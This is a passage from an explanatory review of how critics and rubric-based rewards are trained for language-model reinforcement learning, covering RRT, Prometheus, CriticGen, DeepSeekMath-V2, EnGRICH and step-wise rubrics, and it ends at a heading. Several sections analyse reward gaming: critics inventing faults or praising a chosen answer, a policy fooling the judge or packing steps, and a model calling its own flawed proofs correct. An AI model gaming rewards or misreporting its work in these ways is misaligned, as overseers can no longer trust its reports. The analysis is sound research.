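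Yazdani and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on four datasets. The share of criteria met averaged 73.4% with ordinary GRPO and 75.1% with RRT, a gain of 1.7 points. Each condition had only one training run, so part of the gain could be due to chance. The gain also disappeared with other policies. RRT was 0.2 points behind GRPO with Qwen3.5-2B and 0.1 ahead with Llama-3.1-8B. The gains were 0.1 to 0.7 points when the medical and science policies were tested on two other benchmarks.

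Equal sums are also less common than one would expect from the argument. In groups of eight medical answers, 5.8% of pairs tied under the weighted sum and 3.6% under RRT. In science, RRT lowered the share of tied pairs only from 20.6% to 19.1%, since no formula can separate two answers with identical verdicts.

The model's central assumption is that every criterion indicates one shared quality. Some evidence supports this, since the estimated quality explains 73% to 85% of the statistical dependence between pairs of verdicts. Much of the rest comes from criteria with similar wording, which RRT counts as separate evidence. But the shared factor could partly be length rather than quality, because longer answers tend to meet more criteria.

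In another, less favourable test, Yazdani and colleagues hid the verdict on one criterion and used the others to predict which answers met it. RRT ranked an answer that met the criterion above one that didn't 65.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A plain average of the other verdicts did equally well, so the estimated difficulties and discriminations didn't improve the prediction. An answer's other verdicts therefore only weakly predict any particular one.

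The assumption of a single quality scale is most doubtful where criteria conflict. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, coverage rose while appropriateness fell, and a single scale can't represent both changes. RRT also requires every discrimination to be positive. If answers that advise emergency care tend to be short and to miss the other items, the model can at best give that criterion a discrimination close to zero, so the most important advice hardly affects the reward. Yazdani and colleagues suggest that rubrics with such trade-offs may need several quality scales.

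RRT may be more useful for saving money. Between 52% and 81% of criteria received the same verdict for every answer in a group, which means that many judge calls reveal no difference between the answers. The model can predict which criteria will be most informative and send only those to the judge. When Yazdani and colleagues had only half the criteria judged, RRT scored within 0.1 points of ordinary GRPO with full judging. Each training step on the medical and science data also took 24% to 29% less time than a step of RRT with full judging.

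## How is a critic trained to write and score critiques?

Most of the verdicts so far have come from general-purpose models, and the good models are slow. A small model trained only to assess answers can be much faster. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) timed two models on a 24-feature rubric. OpenAI's o3 took 17 seconds per piece of work, while their own 4-billion-parameter critic took about one second.

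A developer can train a critic's scores by comparing them with an expert's. The written critique is harder to train because there are many correct ways to describe a fault, and a fluent description of a fault that doesn't exist looks much like a description of a real one.

### Imitating a stronger model

The simplest method is supervised training, in which a model learns to reproduce finished critiques. In *Prometheus*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) wrote 50 rubrics by hand and had GPT-4 expand them to 1,000. Each rubric has one criterion and describes what earns each score from 1 to 5. GPT-4 then wrote 20 instructions per rubric and five answers per instruction, one for each score, with feedback on every answer. The 100,000 examples contain equal numbers of each score, so a critic can't do well just by favouring one score. The researchers trained a 13-billion-parameter Llama model to read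 an instruction, an answer, the rubric and a reference answer, and to write feedback followed by a score.

On 45 answers, each with its own rubric, the critic's scores correlated with human scores at 0.897. GPT-4's correlated at 0.882, which is practically the same on so few answers. Annotators preferred the critic's feedback to GPT-4's in 58.6% of comparisons, and when they rejected it, they mainly complained that it was too critical. The critic did less well on material unlike its training data. On three outside benchmarks, its scores correlated with GPT-4's at only about 0.47.

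Training on written feedback improved the critic's scores. When Kim and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter version on scores alone, its correlation with the reference scores fell from 0.847 to 0.673 for new rubrics from the same source. On an outside benchmark, the drop was much smaller, from 0.457 to 0.413. Leaving out the reference answer lowered the correlation even more in both tests.

However, nobody checked whether the answers deserved their reference scores. Each reference score is simply the score that GPT-4's answer was meant to match when it was written. When GPT-4 later scored such answers, its scores correlated with the intended ones at only about 0.74. The trained critic reached 0.86, so it may partly have learned to recognise how GPT-4 writes a deliberately mediocre answer.

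*CriticGen* (Du, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) used the same approach with stronger teachers and a filter. The researchers trained two models. The first reads a question and an answer and writes a rubric for that answer, with about eight dimensions scored from 0 to 5. The second takes one dimension at a time and writes a score, a reason, a suggested edit and a rewritten answer. GPT-5 wrote the training examples, including about 1.2 million for the second model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then scored the same items, and the researchers kept only the examples whose three scores matched.

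The best version of the critic had a correlation of 0.956 with the reference scores, compared with 0.921 for GPT-5. But GPT-5 produced the reference scores, which come from the data that passed the filter. The critic therefore matches GPT-5's earlier scores more closely than GPT-5 itself does, but this doesn't show that it judges better. The filter also removed every case on which the three models disagreed, where a good critic would be most useful.

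To test the suggested edits, Du and colleagues had GPT-5 score each answer before and after the rewrite. A trained 7-billion-parameter critic improved 73.2% of answers and made 6.7% worse. The same model without the training improved 69.5% and made 10.8% worse, so training helped modestly. A 4-billion-parameter critic improved 73.5% of answers when it wrote all four parts, but only 60% to 62% when the researchers left out the reason, left out the suggestion, or kept only the rewrite.

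*CriticGen* doesn't use reinforcement learning. To use its rubrics as a GRPO reward, a developer would have to score the whole group of answers to a prompt with one rubric. Each rubric is currently specific to one answer, so 16 answers to the same prompt would get 16 different rubrics, and the answers' scores would not be comparable.

More fundamentally, imitation training makes the teacher's words more likely whether or not they are true, and it gives the critic no feedback on whether its own critiques are correct. Reinforcement learning can provide that feedback, as long as the developer can tell a good critique from a bad one.

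### The right score for the wrong reason

When GRPO trains a critic, each group consists of several critiques of the same answer. The obvious reward is for matching an expert's score. Suppose an expert gives an answer about the father on a blood thinner 0.5 out of 1 because it doesn't warn against aspirin. If one critique gives 0.5 and points out the missing warning, and another gives 0.5 but falsely claims that the answer tells the family to wait until morning, both earn the full reward.

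The problem is worse when the critic only has to say which of two answers is better, because a guess is right half the time. To measure how this affects a critic's reasons, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, compared them with annotators' written reasons for preferring one answer to another. They had GPT-5 split the annotators' reasons into separate points, then calculated the share of these points that also appeared among the critic's reasons. Each of the critic's reasons could match only one point, so a single vague remark couldn't count several times.

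In one example, a user asks for advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called "Tips". Both o3 and the smaller o3-mini chose the same answer as the annotators, but o3 matched three of the annotators' four points and o3-mini matched none. o3 noted that the other answer exceeded the limit and never named the product. o3-mini praised the better answer's emojis and its heading, which claimed that the texts were under 100 characters, but didn't check the claim.

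The researchers then trained a critic with GRPO under each of two rewards. The first depended only on whether the critic chose the right answer. The second multiplied the first by a score for how well the critic's reasons matched the annotators' points.

| Training reward | Annotators' points matched, general data | Annotators' points matched, creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 25.1% | 23.9% |
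| Right choice | 21.1% | 16.8% |
| Right choice × matching reasons | 37.2% | 25.3% |

Before training, 18% of the reasons praised one answer without comparing it to the other. This share rose to 62% for the first critic, which was rewarded only for the right choice, and fell below 0.1% for the second, which was trained with the combined reward. The first critic seems to have learned to choose an answer first and then praise it. During training, the two critics earned almost the same reward for their choices, so a developer who watched only that reward would not have noticed that the first critic's reasons were getting worse.

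A critic can also find a real fault that the annotators didn't mention, so a low match doesn't prove that its reasons are false. Even the best models matched only about 40% of the annotators' points. But it is hard to attribute the increase in one-sided praise to critics judging better than the annotators.

The combined reward also made the critic more useful for training a language model. Wang and colleagues trained a model with each critic. On creative writing, the model scored 69.1% with the critic trained on the combined reward and 62.0% with the other. On difficult general prompts, the scores were 21.2% and 19.1% respectively, with overlapping confidence intervals.

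Rewarding the reasons alone didn't work, because the critic then wrote reasons that matched the annotators' but made a final choice that contradicted them. The combined reward can also miss false reasons, because it scores reasons by average precision, which penalises a false reason only if a matching one comes after it. If the annotators made two points and the critic lists both first, followed by three invented ones, it still gets the full score for its reasons.

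### Checking whether the faults exist

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) dealt directly with the problem of critics inventing faults. They wanted to train a model to write mathematical proofs, which often have no final answer to check, so they first trained a critic to assess proofs.

They collected 17,503 competition problems that ask for a proof and had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of these. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a sound proof with small errors or omitted details gets 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error gets 0. The critic reads the problem and the proof, describes any faults and gives one of the same three scores. Its reward is

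$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

where *s* is the expert's score and *s*′ is the critic's. The critic gets 1 for the expert's score, 0.5 for a neighbouring score, and 0 for confusing a perfect proof with a worthless one. A critique in the wrong format gets nothing.

This reward encourages the critic to hedge. Suppose the critic assigns a proof a 40% chance of being perfect, a 40% chance of being fatally flawed and a 20% chance of being in between. A score of 0.5 gets an average reward of 0.6, while a score of 0 or 1 gets only 0.5. The larger problem is that the reward depends only on the score, so a critic that scores a flawed proof correctly still gets the maximum reward even if it invents the reason.

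The researchers' solution was to train a second model to check the critiques. Experts scored critiques by an early version of the critic, again with 0, 0.5 or 1. A critique gets 0 if all the faults it names are wrong and 0.5 if only some of them are. It gets 1 if every fault is real, the wording is accurate, and the score follows from the faults. The checker learned to predict these scores by the same reinforcement learning as the critic. The critic's reward then became a product:

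$$R = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

where the last factor is the checker's score. For a proof with one small gap, which the expert scores 0.5, four critiques would earn the following:

| Critique | Critic's score | Score reward | Checker's score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the gap | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Names the gap and an invented error | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
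| Names only an invented error | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Finds no fault | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The last row follows from an explicit rule that the checker must accept any critique that names no faults, even if the proof has obvious errors. The checker therefore catches invented faults but not missed ones, which only the score reward penalises. If a proof may have a small gap that the critic can't find, the critic does better to pass the proof than to invent a fault, but passing a proof with a fatal error gets no reward.

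On proofs held out from training, the average quality of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the critic's scores were as accurate as before. The checker that measured this quality also supplied part of the reward, so the rise shows that the critic learned to write critiques that the checker scores highly. The critic probably invented fewer faults, but it may also have learned to describe faults in ways that make the checker more likely to accept them. Expert scores for a sample of critiques from before and after training would have settled the question.

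### Labelling new proofs automatically

As the model that writes proofs improves, its errors become harder to find, and so do the labels for training the critic. Shao and colleagues automated the labelling in these steps:

1. The critic assesses each new proof many times.
2. For every critique that reports a fault, the checker gives several assessments, and the critique counts as valid if most of them confirm it.
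3. If enough of the critiques with the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score.
4. If no critique reports a valid fault, the proof gets 1.
5. The researchers discard the remaining proofs or send them to experts.

This works because a critic that often misses a fault may still find it occasionally. If it has a 20% chance of noticing a fault, there is a 97% chance that at least one of 16 critiques mentions it. Confirming a fault is also easier than finding one. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labels completely. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgements, but they don't give a figure.

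However, a proof gets a label of 1 if the critic can never detect its error, and the next version of the critic is then trained on that label to accept the proof.

The critic then supplied the reward for the model that writes proofs, which must also assess its own work. The reward is 0.76 times the critic's score for the proof plus 0.24 times a score for the self-assessment, which again must be accurate and name real faults. A worthless proof earns 0.24 if the model correctly identifies its faults and 0 if the model presents it as perfect. Shao and colleagues added the self-assessment score because a model asked to write and assess a proof in a single response tended to call it correct even when the separate critic easily found errors. The same bias could affect any method that lets the policy judge its own answers, as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 do.

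The best evidence for the whole system comes from mathematicians' grades of its final proofs. It solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. The system generated many proofs per problem and kept revising the ones it rated highest, so a critic that often passed bad proofs would probably have ruined the results. The results don't isolate the critic's contribution, though, and proofs are an unusually favourable case because experts mostly agree on what counts as an error.

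### Covering the points that matter

A critique of an open-ended answer can be true and still overlook what matters most. For example, a critic might correctly say that an answer to the family is rather long but not notice that it leaves out the hospital. Several methods therefore compare a critique with a human-written one. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) rewards similarity to human critiques, but this signal is right only 85.71% of the time, which the paper links to unstable training. *R-Align* (2026) has a model decide, yes or no, whether a critique identifies the same decisive differences as a reference. Even its 14-billion-parameter critic had the wrong reasons for 15% to 29% of its correct choices, depending on the benchmark.

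Human critiques are expensive, and most preference data come without them. *ConsistRM* (2026) instead samples several critiques of the same input and rewards those most similar to the rest. This discourages fabrications that appear in only one critique, but it also rewards any mistake that most of the critiques share.

*EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) instead uses a small number of human critiques to learn what a critique should cover. Its critic compares two answers, writes a critique and names the better answer. The training data are 12,000 answer pairs with human critiques and 48,000 with only a preference.

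A strong language model first turns each human critique into a list of key points. A second model, the rubric generator, learns to write such lists from the prompt and the two answers alone, so it can also write them for the 48,000 pairs without critiques. A third model, the verifier, compares the critic's text with the list and gives each key point one of three labels. *MATCH* means that the critique covers the point correctly, *MISSING* that it omits the point or covers it only partly, and *INCORRECT* that it gets the point wrong. If *m*, *u* and *e* are the numbers of points with these labels, the score is

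$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

This is an F1 score. Precision is *m*/(*m* + *e*), the share of the points the critic covered that it got right, and recall is *m*/(*m* + *u* + *e*), the share of all points that it got right. With three matches, one missing point and one incorrect point, precision is 3/4, recall is 3/5, and the score is 6/(6 + 1 + 2) = 0.67. The critic scores higher if it omits a point than if it gets it wrong, so leaving out the incorrect point would have raised the score to 6/8 = 0.75. If it had instead covered the missing point correctly but kept the mistake, the score would be 8/10 = 0.80.

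A critique gets a reward of −1 if its format is wrong and 0 if it prefers the wrong answer, however good its text is. If it prefers the right answer, it gets 1 plus a multiple of *q*. A worthless critique that guesses the right answer therefore still gets 1, whereas it would get 0 in *DeepSeekMath-V2* and *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, where the reward is a product. If every critique in the group prefers the right answer, the 1 cancels out and only differences in *q* matter.

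If every critique in a group prefers the wrong answer, all the rewards are 0 and GRPO has no training signal. In that case, Li and colleagues pick one of the critiques and give the critic the key points and their labels, but not which answer is better. If the critic's revised critique prefers the right answer, it replaces the old one. Training reinforces the revised critique as a response to the original input alone, so the critic learns to judge without the hints.

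The rubric generator also keeps learning. It receives a higher reward when its key points rank critiques with the right preference above those with the wrong one. On pairs with human critiques, its ranking should also match the ranking from the human key points.

The researchers tested their critics on seven benchmarks of human preferences and correctness. The average scores were as follows:

| Training reward | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
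|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| Right choice only | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| Right choice and matching reasons | 65.9 | 66.6 |
| Right choice and similarity to human critiques | 66.3 | 67.2 |
| Right choice and key points | 69.2 | 70.3 |

The third row uses the approach of *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* but shows none of the gains reported there. However, that approach needs human reasons, so it could use only the 12,000 pairs that include them, while the plain reward in the second row used all 60,000.

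Continued training of the rubric generator was essential. When Li and colleagues stopped it after the first stage, the 12-billion-parameter critic averaged 66.7, lower than the 67.4 it averaged with no reward for the critique. Rewarding critiques against a slightly wrong list of key points can therefore be worse than not rewarding them. The key-point reward had its largest effect on the quality of the critiques. GPT-5.5 rated 25.8% of the critiques behind correct choices as unreliable without this reward, and 17.1% with it.

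The researchers also used the 12-billion-parameter critics as reward models to train a small Qwen policy for 100 steps. The policy's score for following exact instructions rose from 84.8 to 87.1 with the key-point critic but fell to 83.7 with the critic trained only on choices. Its creative writing score rose from 15.2 to 21.4 with the key-point critic and to 19.2 with the choice-only critic.

The key-point score counts only mistakes about points on the list, so a critique can cover every key point, add a fault that doesn't exist, and still earn the full score. The checker in *DeepSeekMath-V2* looks for invented faults but ignores missed ones. Using both checks would cover more errors, but neither paper tries it.

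### A critic for coding agents

All of these methods need someone to say how good an answer is, which people seldom do in everyday use. Wang, Chen and colleagues trained their critic on about 150,000 pieces of work by coding agents, each running from a user's request to the agent's report that it has finished. They measured success by *code survival*, the share of the agent's lines that remain in the final version of the change the project accepts. They could calculate it for only 4% of the pieces.

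To learn from the other 96%, they wrote a rubric of 24 features visible in the record of the work. Thirteen describe the agent's behaviour, such as misunderstanding the request or testing too little. Nine describe the user's reaction, such as asking to undo the change, and two describe technical failures outside the agent's control. o3 labelled every piece of work without seeing whether the code survived. The critic then learned to predict the features and success together. Its critique consists only of scores, with no text. It predicts the user's reaction from the agent's work alone.

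The researchers tested the critic on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems on which tests decide whether a solution works. Two Claude models made four attempts each at every problem. In the first test, the critic picked the best of the eight. In the second, it saw the attempts in turn and accepted the first one with a predicted chance of success above 50%. The results cover only the 148 problems that some attempts solved and others didn't:

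| Critic trained on | Solved by the chosen attempt (best of 8) | Gain from early stopping | Attempts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark tasks only | 45.6% | +12.9 points | 5.12 |
| Code survival | 63.6% | +19.1 points | 1.76 |
| Code survival and 24 features | 73.8% | +17.7 points | 1.35 |
| No critic (random choice) | 57.9% | – | 8 |

Adding the features improved the choice among eight attempts by 10 points. The critic beats random choice by 15.9 points on the problems where the choice matters, but by about 4.7 points over the whole benchmark, because the choice makes no difference on the other 352 problems.

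Much of that lead may also come from recognising which Claude model made an attempt. The critic gained 14.8 points when it chose among four attempts drawn from both models, but only 3.9 when all four came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 2.6 when all four came from Claude Opus 4.5. Telling a stronger agent's work from a weaker one's is useful when a developer runs several agents, but it would not help in GRPO, where the same policy writes every answer.

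The early-stopping figures are hard to interpret. The critic trained only on benchmark tasks chose worse than chance among eight attempts, yet it appears to gain 12.9 points by stopping early, so some of the reported gain must come from something other than good judgement. The features didn't increase this gain, but they did reduce the number of attempts.

How the critic was trained on survival mattered as much as its features. The best critic counted work as successful only if every line survived. A critic trained with the same 24 features to predict the exact share of surviving lines got 45.6%, again worse than chance. Even the best critic was only moderately good on real work. Given one successful and one unsuccessful piece, it scored the successful one higher 69% of the time.

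Wang and colleagues suggest using the critic as a reward in reinforcement learning but don't test this. They did use it to select examples for supervised training, and the resulting agent solved 239 of the 500 problems, compared with 233 before training and 231 after training on random examples. Selecting examples whose code had survived worked much better, with 252 problems solved, so real outcomes are preferable to the critic's predictions where they exist.

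### Rewarding a critique for what it achieves

Researchers can also judge a critique by whether it helps the policy improve its answer. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) had a critic comment on a policy's first answer, then had the same policy revise it. A judge rated the critiques from larger critics more highly, but the revised answers were hardly any better. A larger policy benefited much more from the same critique, so a critique can be correct and still be too difficult for the policy to follow.

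One option is to reward the critic for how much the policy's answer improves after the critique. But a policy often improves its answer on a second attempt anyway, so a critic that invents a fault would get credit for the improvement. GRPO removes part of this problem because all the critiques in a group concern the same first answer, but luck in the individual revisions still affects the reward.

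Kim and colleagues compared three rewards, all from the same judge model, gpt-oss-120b. For the first, the judge rates the critique without seeing the revision. For the second, it rates only whether the revised answer is better. For the third, called TAIScore, the judge sees the prompt, both answers and the critique. It gives a single score from 1 to 10 based on whether the critique identifies a real weakness, whether the policy followed the critique, and whether that particular weakness improved.

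They trained an 8-billion-parameter critic with each reward and had an untrained policy of the same size revise its answers to writing tasks. The benchmark's own evaluator scored the revised answers, so the critics could not gain just by fitting the judge used in training. The answers averaged 72.33 before revision.

| Feedback to the policy | Change in score |
|---|---|
| None, only a request to revise | +0.97 |
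| Generic advice | +1.01 |
| TAIScore critique of a different answer | +0.55 |
| Critique by gpt-oss-120b, without training | +1.49 |
| Critic rewarded for the quality of its critique | +1.90 |
| Critic rewarded for a better revision | +2.11 |
| Critic rewarded with TAIScore | +2.78 |

The control conditions are the most informative part of the table. A plain request to revise produced almost two-thirds as much gain as critiques from the much larger gpt-oss-120b, so an evaluation without this control would have greatly overrated those critiques. The content of the TAIScore critiques mattered, because a critique of a different answer helped less than no critique.

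The choice between the first two rewards made little difference. The researchers next trained the policy with DPO to prefer its improved revisions to its first answers, after which it wrote better answers without a critic. The policy scored 75.2 when the critic used in training was rewarded for quality, 75.6 when it was rewarded for better revisions, and 76.0 when it was rewarded with TAIScore. The reported error ranges are about 0.1, but they come from generating answers three times with the same trained model, and retraining could change the scores by more. Human readers preferred the TAIScore policy's answers to those of the policy trained with gpt-oss-120b's critiques on 35 of 50 prompts, and preferred the latter's on 7. They didn't compare TAIScore with the two simpler rewards.

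If a critique's value depends on which model uses it, a critic should do best with the policy it was trained for. Kim and colleagues trained three critics from the same starting model, each with a different policy, and used all three to improve Qwen3-8B. The gain was 3.6 points with the critic trained with Qwen3-8B itself, 2.8 with the one trained with Qwen3-4B, and 2.3 with the one trained with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. A policy also changes as it learns, so they updated the critic and the policy in turn for three rounds. This raised the final score from 76.0 to 76.7 with the same total training data.

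## Can scores and justifications be tied to particular reasoning steps?

A critique can identify the exact line where a solution goes wrong, but most training methods lose this information when they turn the critique into a reward. For example, the critic in *DeepSeekMath-V2* might find a gap in the last line of a proof, but GRPO applies one score to the whole text, so it discourages the sound lines as much as the faulty one.

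Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, measured how often credit goes to the wrong steps. They took 1,000 solutions to mathematics problems by an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and had a language model judge each step. Their counts cover 997 of the solutions:

| Final answer | Solutions | Correct steps | Wrong steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 388 | 1,578 | 350 (18.2%) |
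| Wrong | 609 | 1,622 (49.9%) | 1,630 |

A reward for the final answer therefore reinforces 350 wrong steps and discourages 1,622 correct ones. The second number is probably too high because the judge was told to assume that all earlier steps were correct, so a step that follows logically from a mistake counts as correct even though it doesn't help solve the problem.

The counts also show why rewarding final answers works. About 82% of the wrong steps are in solutions with wrong answers, compared with 51% of the correct steps, so over many solutions this reward discourages wrong steps more often than correct ones. The reward is still noisy for individual steps, and scoring each step is a way to reduce that noise.

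### Rewarding each step

Xie and colleagues call their method Step-wise Rubrics as Rewards. To write the rubrics, GPT-5 solves each of about 16,500 problems several times, then compares its correct and flawed solutions. A rubric has 7.5 items on average. *SUGGEST* items are the key steps of a standard solution, *PITFALL* items are typical mistakes, and *BONUS* items are optional insights such as a shortcut. Another item checks the final answer. Training then works like this:

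1. The policy writes each solution under numbered step headings.
2. A judge, gpt-oss-20b, decides for every item whether the solution meets it (or makes the mistake, for a *PITFALL*) and which step it belongs to.
3. Each item that applies changes the reward of its step. The *SUGGEST* items share a total of +0.8, the *BONUS* items +1 and the *PITFALL* items −1.
4. The system compares each step's reward with the rewards for the step of the same number in the other solutions to the problem.
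5. Every token in the step receives the result of this comparison plus the usual GRPO advantage for the whole solution.

For step *k* of solution *i*, the total is

$$A_{i,k} = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma} + \frac{d_{i,k} - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

Here *r* is the reward for a correct final answer plus a small reward for following the format, and *d* is the sum of the item rewards in the step. Each μ is a mean and each σ is a standard deviation across the group.

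One of the training problems gives *x* + 1/*y* = 3 and *y* + 1/*x* = 4 and asks for *xy* + 1/(*xy*). Its rubric has three *SUGGEST* items, worth 0.27 each: multiply the two equations to get 12, expand the product to *xy* + 2 + 1/(*xy*), and subtract 2 to get 10. The *PITFALL* is forgetting the 2. Suppose that the policy writes just two solutions, each with one item per step. Solution A is correct, while solution B forgets the 2 and answers 12. Leaving the *BONUS* item aside, they score as follows:

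| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: rubric reward | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| B: rubric reward | 0.27 | −1 | 0 |
| A: after comparison | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| B: after comparison | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| A: with final-answer advantage | +1 | +2 | +2 |
| B: with final-answer advantage | −1 | −2 | −2 |

B's first step is correct but receives −1 because B's final answer is wrong. The method adds a signal where the solutions differ but does not remove this misplaced penalty. The penalty does little harm here because A's first step is nearly identical and receives +1.

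Xie and colleagues keep the two parts of the formula separate so that noise in the rubric scores can't affect the credit for a right answer. A policy can still raise a solution's overall advantage by fooling the judge about a step, contrary to their claim, because the rubric part is added directly to the advantage and is typically about as large as the final-answer part. The separation also made little difference to average accuracy, which fell only from 72.53% to 72.06% when they merged the two rewards before calculating the advantage.

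### Accuracy and sound reasoning

The researchers trained two Qwen models and tested them on six mathematics benchmarks. The third row is DAPO, a refined version of GRPO, and the fourth is the method of Gunjal and colleagues.

| Reward | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 53.40 | 54.63 |
| Final answer, GRPO | 58.54 | 61.65 |
| Final answer, DAPO | 67.26 | 72.31 |
| Rubric, one score per solution | 68.96 | 73.06 |
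| Rubric, one score per step | 72.53 | 75.81 |

The last two rows use the same rubrics and judge, so the difference between them is good evidence for scoring steps. With the smaller model, step scoring still led by 2.9 to 4.3 points when the rubrics contained only one type of item, and by 2 points when the judge had only 4 billion parameters. On code, its lead over whole-solution rubrics was smaller, at 0.2 to 1.5 points on four benchmarks.

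The evidence that the reasoning itself became sounder is much weaker. Xie and colleagues had each 8-billion-parameter model attempt the 30 problems of AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition, and counted the solutions with a right answer and no wrong step. The model trained with whole-solution rubrics produced 10 out of 29 (34.5%), leaving out one solution that had no readable steps. The model trained with step rewards produced 14 out of 30 (46.7%). A difference of four problems could easily be chance. All 14 right answers from the step-trained model had sound reasoning, compared with 10 of the other model's 12.

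Step rewards also seemed to reduce aimless repetition. In a larger sample of 960 solutions per model, Xie and colleagues classed 48.1% as looping with whole-solution rubrics and 26.5% with step rewards. By the same definition, the untrained model looped in 56.8% of its solutions, although they attribute the looping to whole-solution rubrics. The number of phrases in which the model corrects itself rose sharply, from 0.9 per solution before training to 25.4 with whole-solution rubrics and 14.8 with step rewards. The comparison doesn't include a model trained on final answers alone, so the increase might have happened without any rubric.

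### Is step 3 the same step in every solution?

The method compares steps that have the same number, although two solutions may divide the work differently. Suppose solution C multiplies the equations and expands the product in step 1, then subtracts 2 in step 2. If the group contains only A and C, C's first step gets 0.53 and A's gets 0.27, so the comparison gives +1 to C's and −1 to A's. The second steps tie, and A's third step gets 0 because C has no third step. Training therefore discourages A's first step for doing only one thing, even though both solutions are flawless.

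Xie and colleagues acknowledge that a policy could pack several operations into one step, but they expect this to make the reward coarser, not larger. The example shows that packing can make the reward larger, at least for a policy that packs more into a step than the rest of its group does. Something similar happened in their own experiments when they left out the comparison between solutions. The policy put all its reasoning under "Step 1", and average accuracy fell to 56.76%.

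Step numbers can also shift even when no steps are packed together. Several sample solutions in the paper begin with a step called "Understand the problem", which raises the number of every later step by one.

Better credit for individual steps is hard to accept as the only explanation for the gains. The smaller model gained more on benchmarks with more steps per solution, which Xie and colleagues present as support for their method. But the larger model gained 6.6 points on Minerva, where solutions average only 1.6 steps, so a step reward is almost the same as a reward for the whole solution. It gained 0.8 points on AIME 2025, where solutions average 3.6 steps.

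It would be fairer to compare the solutions one rubric item at a time. For example, the system could compare the verdicts on "expands the product correctly" across all the solutions, then credit the step that contains the expansion. A and C would have identical verdicts on every item, so neither would lose credit. Xie and colleagues didn't test this.

### Checkpoints in a proof

Markers in mathematics competitions already work this way, giving points for particular results wherever they appear in a proof. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, had experts mark 435 proofs by three language models on the 0-to-7 scale that many competitions use. One problem asks for a proof that a certain polynomial has a root that isn't a real number. Its marking scheme has four checkpoints:

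| Checkpoint | Points |
|---|---|
| Reduces the problem to its simplest case | 1 |
| Shows that two related polynomials have a zero coefficient in the same position | 2 |
| Deduces that a third polynomial has two zero coefficients in a row | 2 |
| Proves that such a polynomial can't have only distinct real roots | 2 |

The scheme also deducts a point for a minor gap, and it caps the score at 6 if a proof doesn't justify the reduction and at 5 if the final part is flawed. If a proof reaches the first three checkpoints and earns 1 of the 2 points for the last, its points add up to 6, but the second cap lowers the score to 5. Some statements earn nothing, such as naming a theorem without using it.

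Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the schemes from reference solutions, and the experts judged about 85% of the schemes reasonable and of high quality. Ma and colleagues told the experts to use a scheme as a guide and to give full credit for valid proofs that use a different approach. A judge that follows *SUGGEST* items literally would mark down such a proof, because the items describe the standard approach.

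For the 41% of proofs that more than one expert marked, the scores were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. This doesn't show that the experts agreed on the faults, because two markers can both give a proof 5 when one objects to the reduction and the other to the last checkpoint.

Marking schemes helped language models a great deal. The table gives the average distance between a model's score and the experts' score, in points out of 7:

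| Grader | No help | Reference solution | Marking scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 |

Without help, all the graders were too generous, by 0.9 to 2.6 points on average. Part of the improvement from seeing the marking schemes was bound to happen, because the experts had used the same schemes to decide what deserved points. This is what a developer wants when training with one fixed scheme, but it is weaker evidence of whether the graders understand the proofs.

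### Labelling every step

Checkpoint scores show what a proof achieved but don't label its individual steps. In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) collected such labels for reasoning about a given text. Ten language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages and questions from logic exams, writing out their reasoning in steps. Annotators labeled a step *faithful* if the text supported everything it claimed, directly or by valid deduction, and otherwise chose one of four types of error. For the Wikipedia passages, these were making an unsupported claim, contradicting the text, attaching a fact to the wrong person or thing, and overlooking evidence. The logic questions had four other types, such as reversing cause and effect.

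Two trained annotators labelled every step in the test set of 437 solutions. Cohen's kappa was 0.82 for whether a step was faithful and 0.75 for the type of error. This is high agreement, especially since Pham and colleagues had picked solutions on which three judge models disagreed. However, the annotators first decided whether each solution was suitable for the task, which may have removed some of the least clear cases.

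Even with a kappa of 0.82, two annotators will disagree on at least one step in about a third of solutions, if disagreements are independent. Given the share of unfaithful steps, that kappa corresponds to agreement on roughly 91% of steps, and a solution has 4.7 steps on average.

The labels also confirm that a right answer is weak evidence of sound reasoning. Of the solutions with at least one unfaithful step, 49.5% still reached the right answer. The corresponding figure for Xie and colleagues' mathematics solutions is 25% (194 of 785). Calculation mistakes may be more likely to lead to a wrong answer, though the *GRACE* solutions are also not a random sample.

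### Agreeing on where a fault lies

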